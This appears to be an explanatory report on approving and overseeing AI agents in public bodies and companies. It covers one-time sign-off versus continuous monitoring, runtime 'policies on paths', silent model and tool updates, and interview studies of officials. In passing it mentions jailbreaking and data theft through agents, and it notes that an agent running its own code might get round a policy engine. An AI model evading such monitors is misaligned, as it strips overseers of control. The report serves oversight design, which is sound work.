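# Approving and overseeing AI agents in government and companies: one-time approval and continuous supervision

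## What are AI agents, and how do organisations usually approve software?

An AI agent is software built on a language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text). It carries out a task in several steps, using databases and other programs, and has some freedom to choose its next action. Government departments and companies that want to use agents have to decide who can approve them, on what evidence, and who supervises them once they are running. Many use their existing procedure for other software, in which separate specialist offices review a project at set points, someone signs off on the launch, and auditors check it again at intervals.

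Interview studies published since 2025 report that this procedure fits agents badly, because an agent takes many actions on its own, changes often and works across departments. In response, some organisations have set up a cross-functional governance committee, a standing group in which technical, legal, security and operational staff decide together on AI projects. Others rely on continuous monitoring, in which they constantly collect and check the records of a running system, and people or automatic rules can step in. Under distributed oversight, a central body writes the rules and the departments that use the agents supervise them day to day. A bounded approval covers a defined range of actions, tools and data, whereas an ordinary approval covers one fixed version of a system.

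### From program to agent

Suppose a resident wants to know whether she needs a permit for a garage, and the town's building office wants software to answer her. The oldest solution is an online form, which a programmer has written to return "permit required" for garages above a certain floor area in a residential zone. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such software hand-coded, and give as examples the platforms that Florida, Texas and California use to decide who is eligible for public benefits. The same entries always produce the same result, and a reviewer can read the rules before anyone uses the software. Review can still be hard, because a person cannot follow thousands of intersecting rules. When the benefits platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or code that distorted the policy.

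The office could offer a chatbot instead. The resident types her question in ordinary words and a language model composes a reply. Nobody wrote a rule for her case, and usually an outside company trained the model, so the office can't inspect the training or fully control the result. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the failure to a launch without enough testing on local law. The chatbot only produced text, and the person reading it decided whether to act on it.

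An agent with the same question looks up the plot in the land register, reads the zoning plan and finds that the street lies in a conservation area, so it also searches the heritage list before drafting a letter. The programs, databases and services it is allowed to call are its tools. The model chose each step based on the result of the last one, without a sequence set by a programmer, and it may use different databases for a neighbour's question. The ordered record of the steps, with the tools called and the data used, is the execution trace. If a clerk must confirm the letter before it goes out, there is a human in the loop. Without the clerk, and with a tool for sending mail, the agent deals with residents by itself.

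Rystrøm and colleagues define agentic systems as those that can pursue complex goals, act with autonomy and affect their environment, a category wide enough to include self-driving cars. For government, they think the important change from chatbots is that officials must judge whether an agent's process, and the limits placed on it, are suitable, as well as whether its answers are correct. Public examples are still few. They offer one, Estonia's Bürokratt, which started as a hand-coded chatbot. The state is rebuilding it around a language model that queries government databases, and they describe it as an early vision.

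### The route to approval

Once the building office decides it wants the agent, a large public body or company sends the project through a series of offices, whose order and titles vary from place to place.

Approval begins with a proposal in which the department sets out the purpose, the cost and the data it needs. The head of department or a budget committee can reject the proposal, and the record of this stage is a signed project brief. A data protection officer then asks which personal information the agent will read, since old permit files contain many names and addresses, and writes or countersigns an impact assessment. The security office examines access rights and connections to other systems and produces a risk assessment, often with conditions attached. The legal department gives a written opinion on whether the office may answer residents in this way and who is responsible for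 a wrong reply. For the launch, a senior manager signs a release document based on all of these papers. An audit follows some time later. It is a retrospective examination, usually periodic and independent, of whether a system and its records meet a standard. Auditors usually cannot switch the service off themselves, so they report their written findings to someone who can.

There is less evidence about who can block a project than this sequence suggests. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and report that dedicated units or individuals are responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility and can veto projects. The interviews provide no comparable evidence about the legal department or the manager who signs the launch. Their powers probably vary, with a legal opinion binding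 in one authority and advisory in another.

The kind of office they describe is a siloed compliance unit, a specialist office that reviews projects separately from the team that builds them and from other reviewers. It usually grants episodic approval, which is permission given at a fixed moment, such as a project's start or launch, with no planned supervision afterwards. It looks at the project again only in an event-triggered review, which happens when a named event occurs. The German officials named several such events: a new kind of data, a new feature, and the move from a proof of concept to an internal prototype. This approach is sensible for the online form, because the form will treat the same entries as it did on the day of the test until somebody edits the rule, so the edit is what needs review.

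### What the reviews are for

Much of the procedure exists because the law requires it. Schmitz and colleagues found well-established governance mostly where there was a legal mandate, and EU law requires the data protection officer to have a standalone position.

The team that built the agent has a deadline and a stake in the launch. A reviewer who reports to someone else and has no part in the project can reject the agent without harming her own work. An outside audit applies the same separation to the whole organisation, since people from outside check the records that its staff wrote.

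A signed release also settles in advance, at least within the organisation, who has to answer for the system, so the record matters even if nobody reads it for years. One of the core public values Rystrøm and colleagues list is that a specific public actor must be able to answer for what the state does. With AI, responsibility could fall on the official who relied on an output, the agency that deployed the system, or the vendor that built it.

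Reviews are also meant to protect equal treatment. Two residents with the same garage on the same kind of plot should get the same answer. Administrative law in most democratic systems also requires the state to give reasons for consequential decisions. Reading the code is not enough to ensure equal treatment. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex or children, but it may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave. Reviewers have to check how the rule affects actual cases, which requires knowledge of benefits as well as software.

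### Why the reviewers sit apart

None of these purposes strictly requires a separate office for each subject. Organisation theory offers several explanations for why such offices exist, the oldest of which comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1921). *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) reprints the relevant passage. In Weber's account, general rules give each modern official a fixed area of competence. Officials have specialist training and work from written documents that their office keeps. Offices form a hierarchy, in which a higher office supervises a lower one but does not simply take over its business. This describes the data protection officer in the permit agent example rather well, since she has the training, the jurisdiction and the file, and the head of the building department cannot decide in her place.

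Weber thought bureaucracy technically superior to any other form of organisation. In the longer extract reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he compares its advantage to that of machine production over production by hand. He also complains that collegiate bodies cause friction and delay and have to compromise between colliding interests, an early objection to the joint committee. Under bureaucracy, he says, officials can deal with business by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". He concedes that it can hinder handling matters "in a manner best adapted to the individuality of each case".

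Weber's account explains the separate offices better than the fixed moments of approval. He lists the regular and continuous fulfilment of duties among the marks of bureaucracy, and nothing in the passage suggests that an office should review something once and then move on. Linking the separate offices to Weber also calls for some caution. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, attributes the use of his name as a synonym for traditional administration to his later readers, not to his own writing. Schmitz and colleagues use the word in that later sense when they call public bodies "overwhelmingly Weberian bureaucracies".

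The American sociologist Peter Blau based his 1970 theory of organisations on measurements of the American agencies that run unemployment insurance and public job placement. The data set he compiled with Richard Schoenherr, the *Employment Security Study, 1966*, covers 53 of these agencies. He drew two generalisations from the findings. As an organisation grows, it divides into more units, but at a slowing rate. This division enlarges the administrative staff, because someone has to coordinate the units.

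Vredevoogd (1972), in *A Formalization of a Theory of Differentiation in Organizations*, expressed the generalisation about size as N = log X, where X is the number of employees and N the number of units. This curve rises ever more slowly, so growth from 100 to 1,000 employees adds as many units as growth from 1,000 to 10,000 (other curves would work as well). For organisations of any real size, the average unit, X/N, gets larger as the organisation grows, while its share of the whole, 1/N, gets smaller, as Blau deduced. His further claim, that managers in larger organisations have more subordinates each, does not follow, because the average size of units does not determine how many subordinates each manager has. Vredevoogd also objected that Blau gave no reason, beyond the data, why size should bring division.

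The part of Blau's theory about coordination helps explain the timing. If every contact between builders and reviewers takes staff time on both sides, an organisation has a reason to combine those contacts into a few fixed appointments. This is an inference from his theory, not a claim he made about software. *Size, Technology, Complexity, and Structural Differentiation*, a later article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, disputes his emphasis on size as the cause of the division itself. It finds the scope of an organisation's task more important, though the causal connection is only moderate. This explanation suits compliance offices better, since a town hall can acquire a data protection officer without growing if a new law adds data protection to its tasks.

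Size and scope do not explain why organisations in different places and industries choose the same solution. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, distinguish three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from the need for legitimacy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when an organisation copies others because it does not know what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same training to every employer. Schmitz and colleagues stress the copying, and suggest that public bodies may adopt review structures without asking whether these suit their own case. Their interviews fit the coercive explanation at least as well, because they found firm structures mainly where the law required them.

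### How US agencies carried out their AI duties

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether US agencies had done what new rules required of them. They divided two presidential orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for signs that agencies had met each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was vague. They report that agencies had implemented 11, or roughly 27 per cent, and had missed the deadline on seven. They could not confirm the remaining 26 either way. These three counts add up to only 44, and the percentages in their table imply that 12 were implemented, not 11.

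Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two duties. Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, five had done so. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes under which it could act. The other duty was to publish a yearly inventory of AI uses, and 168 of 220 agencies did not appear in any. Many of these may have had no AI to list, so the researchers narrowed the count to 49 bodies that an earlier survey had found using AI. Of these, 23 (47 per cent) had published no inventory.

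This can happen even in an agency that documents its systems, as facial recognition at the US border shows. Customs and Border Protection had published six privacy impact assessments, which federal law has required since 2002, and 13 shorter privacy analyses on its biometric border checks. Yet the system was missing from its parent department's inventory. The agency had followed its established privacy routine, but the new inventory requirement, which involved several offices, had not been met. One case proves little, but this is what one would expect where each unit manages its own files.

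Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by orders that left unclear which bodies counted as agencies, what counted as AI, and whether silence meant there was nothing to report. They admit that they could see only public documents and that they gave trivial and important requirements equal weight. Schmitz and colleagues cite the study where they describe AI governance as episodic, but it tells us less about approvals than that suggests, because its counts cover plans, reports and inventories and it did not follow individual projects through review.

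The duties have changed since. Eight federal bodies, among them the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted an inventory or an explanation after the findings came out in December 2022, and Congress wrote the inventory requirement into the defence authorisation act for 2023. The Biden administration then told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and publish compliance plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined whether they had done so. The Trump administration has issued its own memoranda. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, M-25-21 and M-25-22 press agencies to remove barriers to adoption and simplify purchasing, but still require risk management for high-impact AI. The more recent M-26-04 adds demands for transparency, documentation and unbiased outputs from generative AI, particularly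 when agencies buy it.

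## Why does an approval given once lose its value for an agent?

An approval records what reviewers concluded about a system at one moment. For an agent, four mechanisms can make that conclusion outdated or incomplete. The agent changes after launch. It can take more sequences of actions than anyone could test beforehand. One task may pass through several departments' systems, so that no single reviewer sees all of it. And an agent can produce events that need review faster than separate offices can handle them. Arguments for continuous supervision tend to combine the four, although the evidence for each differs and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

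### The agent changes after approval

When a manager signs the release for the permit agent, she approves a particular model with particular tools, instructions and data. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) also count the agent's login rights and the environment it runs in, in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on agents in banking. They warn that a change in any of these can take an agent outside its limits "without any explicit institutional decision".

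An organisation has least control over the model, which it usually reaches through a provider's online service. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update the model, its safety policies and the systems that run it while the address stays the same. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Small differences between tests are weaker evidence of an update, because a model's answers also vary without one. In the 2023 comparison, the same version gave a different answer in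 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases when the researchers asked again.

Organisations can protect themselves by requesting a dated version of a model, which the provider is supposed to leave unchanged, but one experiment casts some doubt on this protection. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same test on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was absent from all eight June repetitions, and the paper concludes that the provider must have changed the model silently. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and a result of exactly zero in every June run could also come from a fault in the experiment. If silent updates do happen, though, the model named in compliance documents may not be the one in service, as *Silent Updates* (2026) warns.

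An agent's tools change too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to any agent that connects. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive releases of such servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent. Over 12 weeks, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. A town hall would probably choose better-maintained servers than the average public one, so these figures probably overstate its problem.

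A software update can change what an identical request does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If an agent asks GitHub's server to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 creates a public one and version 1.4 creates a private one. A reviewer could spot that difference by comparing the two tool descriptions. In other cases the behavior changes but the description does not. One version of the database tool DBHub altered data even in read-only mode, and a later version refused the same request. The public registry of MCP servers would not help the reviewer either, because it keeps no version history of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

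An agent can also gain powers without any new software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved to read a calendar and later connected to email or payments. A review triggered only by new software releases would miss this change.

Data and rules may even change while the agent is working. *EnvOS* (2026) tested what happens when a value changes after an agent has read it but before it acts. In clinic booking, the model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help, in two when reminded to check the source again, and in 15 when shown the new value. In approving insurance claims, it checked the current policy unprompted and succeeded in all ten tasks. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of those ten, and in nine when shown the policy again, although that gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. A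 reviewer who had seen only the insurance result for Opus 5 would have thought the agent safe against outdated information.

Not every change cancels an approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing what the agent has authority to do before and after a change, however large or small it is. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a similar practice in aviation. Under DO-330, the standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft, a changed tool needs new qualification only if the change affects how its outputs relate to the certification objectives. But somebody has to know about a change before they can judge it harmless, so unannounced changes put an approval most at risk.

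### Nobody can test every sequence beforehand

Even an agent that never changed would be hard to test. Suppose the permit agent has five tools and takes 12 actions per case. If it can use any tool at each step, there are 5¹² possible sequences, about 244 million, and a tester who tried one per second would need almost eight years. Most of these sequences make no sense, and the agent would never take them. But the count also leaves out the content of each action, such as which file the agent opens and what it writes in a letter.

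Reviewers can test a sample instead. If 300 realistic cases run without a fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For an agent that handles 400 cases a day, that still allows up to about four faulty cases daily. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails at most once a month on average, they would need about 36,000 faultless tests. Both calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the real ones, and the available evidence on this is poor.

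### What a test score proves at launch

Much of the evidence on agents comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked what a benchmark would need to offer a public body that is deciding whether to use an agent. From seven theories of public administration, automation and innovation they derived these criteria:

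- The benchmark tests meaningful units of work and links them into a process, in which later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones.
- The tasks are realistic, and together they represent the whole job in the right proportions.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or are subject to the same requirements.
- The results include cost and fairness as well as the success rate.

The requirement to test the whole process comes partly from past failures of automated government. Studies of the Dutch benefits affair and of MIDAS, a system used in Michigan, criticise focusing on the decision and neglecting the steps before and after it. A benchmark that gave the permit agent a complete file and required only a yes or no would not test the agent's search through the registers or its letter to the resident.

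The researchers collected more than 1,300 papers and used a language model to sort them. This left 518 benchmarks for agents, of which 308 were realistic. Of those, 94 also tested a process, and eight of these were specific to the public sector, covering court administration, climate finance, logistics and security. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness, so no benchmark met all the criteria.

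Rystrøm and colleagues checked the model's sorting by labelling 54 of the papers by hand. The model and the people agreed poorly on whether a benchmark tested a process, and the model classified benchmarks as doing so about three times as often, so 94 is probably too high. The people were generally stricter than the model, which reassures the researchers, but on the public-sector criterion the people marked 23.5 per cent as meeting it and the model only 15.2 per cent, so the model may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The final count of zero is more reliable than the count of eight, because only one of all 518 benchmarks reported both cost and fairness.

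The benchmarks still have some value despite a zero under such a demanding standard. The researchers offer their criteria as a way to judge how much a public body can learn from a score, and advise officials to treat whatever a benchmark leaves out as a limit on its applicability. So if a vendor presents a high score for office tasks, the town's reviewers learn something about the agent's general ability but little about how it treats two residents with the same garage. To find that out, the town could run the agent on its own old permit cases, whose correct outcomes it knows.

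The study leaves out robustness, including whether an agent performs consistently over repeated runs, because definitions in the literature varied too much. This is a serious gap in the evidence at launch, since an agent may take a different route each time.

### Rules about the whole sequence

If nobody can test every sequence, an organisation can instead write rules that check each sequence as it unfolds. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, whose subtitle is "Policies on Paths", express such a rule as a function:

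π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the execution trace so far, s* is the agent's proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The function's result is the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule. A separate program, the policy engine, calculates this probability before the action and then lets the action through, pauses it or stops the task. The function must give the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can later reproduce every decision.

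Ordinary access rights are a simple special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action, not on the trace. They return 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it does not.

In an invented example, a building office's permit agent is allowed to read case files and send email. It reads a neighbour's objection to a garage, which mentions her illness, and then emails the builder to ask for a missing drawing. Access rights return 0 for both actions. But the town has a rule that once an agent has read health data, a clerk must confirm any message to an outsider. The trace contains the objection and no confirmation, so this rule returns 1 and the policy engine stops the email. If the agent had emailed the builder before reading the objection, the rule would have returned 0 both times, even though the permissions and actions were the same.

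The rule looks at the order of events and ignores the text, so it would also stop a harmless email that mentions nothing from the objection. Each false alarm costs a clerk some time. Kaptein and colleagues also describe graduated rules, which return a higher value the more sensitive the data the agent has touched. To combine several rules they calculate

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

which is meant to be the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. Two rules with values of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Strictly, the formula needs the violations to be independent of each other, and two rules about the same email usually are not. The authors do warn that many low values can add up and block an action that no single rule would have blocked.

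Of the eight example rules in Kaptein and colleagues' framework, three depend only on the agent itself, so a policy engine can check them before a task starts: whether the agent's documentation is complete, whether its definition has changed since registration, and whether it is running at a permitted hour. The other five need the trace or the proposed action, so an approval given in advance cannot settle them. The check for changes may also miss a silent model update by the provider. It compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition, which would presumably stay the same if the definition contains only the model's name.

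Their argument tends to leave out a simpler defence. An agent that cannot send email cannot email a builder about the neighbour's illness, and reviewers can confirm this once, at launch. They could also split the work, so that one program reads objections and another, with no access to them, writes letters. Such restrictions make an agent less useful, and the permit agent needs to both read objections and write letters if it is to answer residents by itself.

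The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. At least two of its three authors belong to Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. In Kyvvu's system the values currently show how serious a concern is, because the company does not yet have the data to turn them into true probabilities. An agent that can write and run its own programs might also get round the engine. The argument that some rules need the trace is logically sound, but the paper gives no evidence of how often agents break such rules or how many violations an engine would catch.

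### One task crosses several departments

The building office runs the permit agent, but the land register may belong to the surveying office, the heritage list to the culture department and the record of paid fees to the treasury. Each of these offices can review the agent's access to its own data and find nothing wrong, but possibly no one has reviewed what the agent can do with all three sources together.

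Kaptein and colleagues describe a harder case with two agents in a bank. One advises clients on confidential deals and the other trades, and the bank must keep their information apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent broke a rule by itself, and only someone who can see both traces can detect the problem. Their function therefore includes the shared record Σ.

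Banks already have enough agents for this to matter. The bank BNY has reported that 20,000 of its employees build agents on one internal platform, according to a paper led by Hsu, a former head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. A faulty entry in the platform's catalogue of tools could affect every agent at once without showing up in the review of any single agent. Hsu and colleagues add that many institutions struggle to say which agents are running and what those agents are allowed to do.

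A data protection officer can already see across departments, though mainly for questions of personal data. A complete trace would also let one reviewer follow a task from start to finish. But the trace contains sensitive data that the departments keep apart, so anyone who reads all of it also crosses the boundary between them. Kaptein and colleagues suggest two levels of access, in which general audits use a record of actions and decisions, and the contents are opened only to investigate incidents.

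Schmitz and colleagues see the division between departments as an old problem of digital projects that agents make worse. A customer service agent, for example, needs the IT, customer service and data units to cooperate and agree on who is responsible for what. That seems right. An ordinary connection between two systems transfers a fixed set of fields that reviewers can list in advance, whereas an agent decides during the task what to fetch and where to use it.

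### More events than the reviewers can handle

Schmitz and colleagues argue that the cost of communication between operating departments and compliance units is already prohibitive, and that frequent events from agents would multiply it. They did not measure this effect, so any example of its size has to be invented.

Suppose the permit agent handles 400 cases a day and takes 12 actions in each, or 4,800 actions in total. If 0.5 per cent of them need a specialist's view, there are 24 referrals a day. At 30 minutes each, these take 12 hours, the work of one and a half full-time specialists. At 0.1 per cent, the referrals would take under two and a half hours, which an existing office could probably absorb, but at 2 per cent they would occupy six specialists.

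Having a clerk confirm every action would be far more expensive. At one minute each, 4,800 confirmations take 80 hours, so the town would need ten clerks to supervise one agent. The town would also gain less control than one might expect from so many confirmations. Hsu and colleagues do not accept human confirmation as evidence of control when the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex.

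Changes to the agent form a second queue. Suppose there are 46 in a year: four new model versions, 12 changes to tools, 20 edits to the instructions and ten new data sources or local rules. An approved version runs for about 8 days on average before the next change. If each change needs a six-week review and one team reviews them one at a time, a year's changes take 276 weeks, more than five years. About five more changes arrive during each review. The town must either run versions that nobody has approved or delay the changes, including any that fix a fault like the one in DBHub's read-only mode.

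The 276 weeks come from giving every change its own full review, which a sensible office would avoid. It could combine the changes into four releases a year, which need only 24 weeks of review, though urgent repairs would then have to wait or go through a faster route. It could also sort the changes and fully review only the serious ones. One team can complete eight six-week reviews a year, so this works if no more than eight of the 46 changes are serious. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes something similar for changes to an agent's set of tools, with a light check after each change and a full evaluation only when the check finds a difference above a set threshold.

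EU law leaves some room for this approach. Under the AI Act, changes that result from a system's own learning do not need a new assessment if the initial assessment already provided for them. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes that this exemption presupposes evidence that an update changed behaviour only where it was meant to. The paper proposes measuring "leakage", the share of decisions that change outside the declared area. A bounded approval would need the same kind of evidence.

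### Ordinary software changes weekly too

Perhaps organisations only need to manage changes to agents as carefully as they manage changes to code. Companies have long released new versions of ordinary software every week, and the same specialist offices have approved it. Even the volume of changes can be manageable. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the payments company Stripe that it merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents every week, after human review.

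The objection is largely correct about the changes themselves. As *Test Before You Deploy* describes ordinary software, an outside component has a version number, and the organisation tests a new version before adopting it. A model on a provider's servers may change without a new version number or a test by the organisation. This is not entirely new. Researchers documented unannounced changes in commercial machine-learning services before language models became common. A familiar remedy is for the organisation to run its own tests on each model update and block it if it fails. That works as long as the provider tells customers about updates and lets them stay on the old version. Agents make the problem larger because they depend on more parts that other people control.

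Cooperation between departments and the number of events are also old problems that agents make worse. Schmitz and colleagues call these "intensifications". Better coordination and more reviewers would help with both, as they would have before agents existed.

Of these mechanisms, only the agent's choice of which steps to take, and in what order, is new for most office software. A large conventional program also has more possible paths than anyone can test, but a reviewer can read each path in the code. When a language model chooses the steps, reviewers have no such code to read, and a successful test does not guarantee that the next run will follow the same steps.

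Organisations already have experience with this problem in managing people. Instead of testing a new clerk on every possible permit case, an office trains her, limits what she may sign, and has a supervisor look at some of her letters, more of them in the first months. The comparison is imperfect because an agent works faster and one mistake can affect more cases. But it suggests why a test before launch, however good, covers only part of what the office would normally want to know about someone who chooses her own next step.

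## What have interviews with public officials found?

Whether specialist offices can keep up with agents depends partly on how those offices work from day to day, which software experiments can't show, so several research groups have interviewed officials. The study closest to the question is a German one by Schmitz and colleagues, presented in July 2025 at REALM, a workshop on language-model agents at a computational linguistics conference in Vienna. It is based on only six interviews, so its findings depend heavily on how the researchers chose the officials and what they asked them.

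### The design of the German study

Schmitz and colleagues asked how well the structures that public bodies already use to govern AI meet the requirements of responsible agent use. They took these requirements from the research literature and grouped them into five areas:

- Distributed implementation means deciding who is responsible for each part of an agent when the parts belong to different departments, and keeping those departments in contact.
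- Visibility means knowing which agents the organisation has, and watching them closely enough while they run to notice misbehaviour and step in.
- Evaluation means testing the whole system on its real task before launch and comparing it with how people do the work now. Operational staff should help design the tests.
- Security covers attacks such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), stealing data through the agent, and flooding it with requests until it fails.
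- Auditing means an outside check on whether the work on visibility, evaluation and security meets proper standards. The researchers noted that nobody had yet established a formal framework for auditing agents.

One hypothesis, derived from public administration theory, is that existing structures are only partly compatible with the requirements of overseeing AI agents. Some of the new tasks would fit into existing offices, while others would change how organisations divide oversight, when it happens and who does it.

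Schmitz then interviewed officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) in February and March 2025. The interviews were held online, in German, and lasted about 30 minutes each. To explain what he meant by an agent, he described a system similar to the permit agent, which drafts replies to residents' questions about building regulations. The officials could correct their transcripts, but none asked for changes. All three researchers read the transcripts, labelled passages and grouped the labels into themes, a method called open coding. They published no quotations, to protect the officials' anonymity, so readers cannot compare the conclusions with what the officials said.

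### How the officials described their present practice

Firm oversight existed mainly where the law required it, so the agencies sent AI projects through their existing offices for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. Few had rules specific to AI, such as requirements to keep logs, and only one of the six officials named an AI-specific body with formal authority. In such an agency, reviewers would ask the permit agent's developers about the names in old files, access rights and whether blind people can use the agent, but it is unclear whether any of them would ask if it gives correct advice about garages.

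Officials in the departments that run projects said that oversight did not generally continue after approval, and that they contacted the reviewers themselves when something relevant changed. A later review therefore depends on the project team noticing the change and recognising that it matters, which it can hardly do when a model is updated without notice.

Several officials described the relationship between project teams and reviewers as adversarial. Reviewers rarely take part in development, so they first see a project after the team has decided its scope and structure. The team may then spend several time-consuming rounds changing them before approval. Some officials reported "self-censorship", meaning they had cut a project back before any reviewer saw it.

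Self-censorship could make an agent safer, as when a team drops access to health records because it expects the data protection officer to refuse. It could also lead a team to drop a useful function that no reviewer would have opposed. Schmitz and colleagues do not report what the teams removed, so we can't tell which is more common. A veto could also make teams reluctant to report later changes, though no published finding involves an official hiding a change.

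The officials also complained that staff outside the digital units have few digital skills and heavy workloads. These staff see supervising imperfect software, or working out how to measure a model's performance, as an extra burden. This is a problem for the evaluation requirement, which needs people who know the work to help design the tests. The officials had better experiences when reviewers were part of the project, for example through joint steering teams.

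### The problems that agents would make worse

Schmitz and colleagues combined these accounts with the literature and concluded that agents intensify three problems that public bodies already have.

One finding is the need for continuous oversight. A log of everything an agent does is of little use unless someone responsible for the work reads it and can act on it. The researchers doubt that separate offices can guarantee this if they get involved only after a specified event. Most officials agreed that some responsibility would have to move to the departments that use the agents.

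Another problem is a shortage of the right skills. The researchers think a new specialist department could handle testing before launch and occasional audits quite well within existing structures. Visibility and evaluation are harder because they require someone who understands both the subject and the technology. A permit clerk can see that a letter misstates the zoning rule but may not understand why the agent wrote it, while a technician may understand why but miss the error. The researchers want some central oversight to remain, partly because an agent may influence the judgement of the staff who supervise it.

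The officials themselves often raised the third problem, coordination between departments. Schmitz and colleagues argue that each department needs enough in-house knowledge to avoid depending on outside units for every question, and a mechanism for working with other departments.

The conclusion about the coordination problem is better supported, because it draws on officials' experience of earlier projects. The claim about continuous oversight relies more on the researchers' own argument about the number of events.

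### How much six interviews can show

All of the officials had attended a certificate course on AI in the public sector, which Schmitz coordinated but did not teach. They were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and perhaps more impatient with obstacles to it. They also knew the interviewer and his interests. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of information security and privacy, so agencies that handle sensitive information, where one would expect the strictest review, may be underrepresented.

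The study describes its participants only as civil servants in AI-related roles. Its account of adversarial relations seems to come mainly from people who had to seek approval. A data protection officer might describe the same meetings as an overdue check on what the data was for.

Another weakness is that the interview guide contains ten questions, most with several parts, for a half-hour conversation. If time was short, the interviewer was to prioritise the questions about the participant's background, current projects and approvals, and the two about agents. The priority list did not include the questions on coordination between departments, testing, monitoring after launch and documentation. Some of the findings about supervision after launch may therefore rest on fewer than six answers, and the study doesn't say how many officials answered each question.

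The interviewers asked officials for predictions about agents. One question was which aspects of the current approach "would need to change", which assumes that something would. Officials can reasonably predict that an overstretched office will struggle with more work, but that is different from having seen it happen, and the study does not report that any of the six agencies was running an agent.

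Schmitz and colleagues nevertheless write that they found "strong evidence" for their hypothesis. They also restate it in a stronger form, in which structures that were "only partially compatible" with agents now face "severe challenges". The six agencies were not a random sample of German public bodies. Even if they had been, a point on which all six officials agreed might hold in as few as 61 per cent of such bodies, at the 95 per cent confidence level. One official named an AI-specific body, which would be compatible with a true share anywhere between less than 1 and 64 per cent.

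Small interview studies can still show that a practice exists and how it works, though they are not meant to measure how common it is. It is useful to know that some project teams shrink their plans before a review, even if only two people mentioned it, and a survey would have missed this unless its designers already knew to ask. The officials also came from three levels of government, so the findings about existing practice are unlikely to reflect the habits of a single ministry. I would trust those findings as a description of how project staff experience review, and treat the findings about agents as informed forecasts.

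The researchers incorrectly state that no specific laws applied to AI systems in Germany at the time. The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 February 2025, just as the interviews were starting, it has banned certain practices and required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. This requirement addresses the shortage of skills that the officials complained about. However, the heavier obligations for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Even in early 2026 most of the Act's provisions did not, according to *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. This explains why the agencies lacked AI-specific oversight in early 2025, though the situation may have changed since.

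### Councils in the United Kingdom

British interviewees gave a similar picture of capacity, but they also described AI use that never reaches a reviewer. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies, recruited through the researchers' own networks and referrals. The interviews took place online between June and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. The case study was support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, which councils have a legal duty to provide. The interviews covered AI in general, mostly chatbots and writing assistants, so they are indirect evidence about agents.

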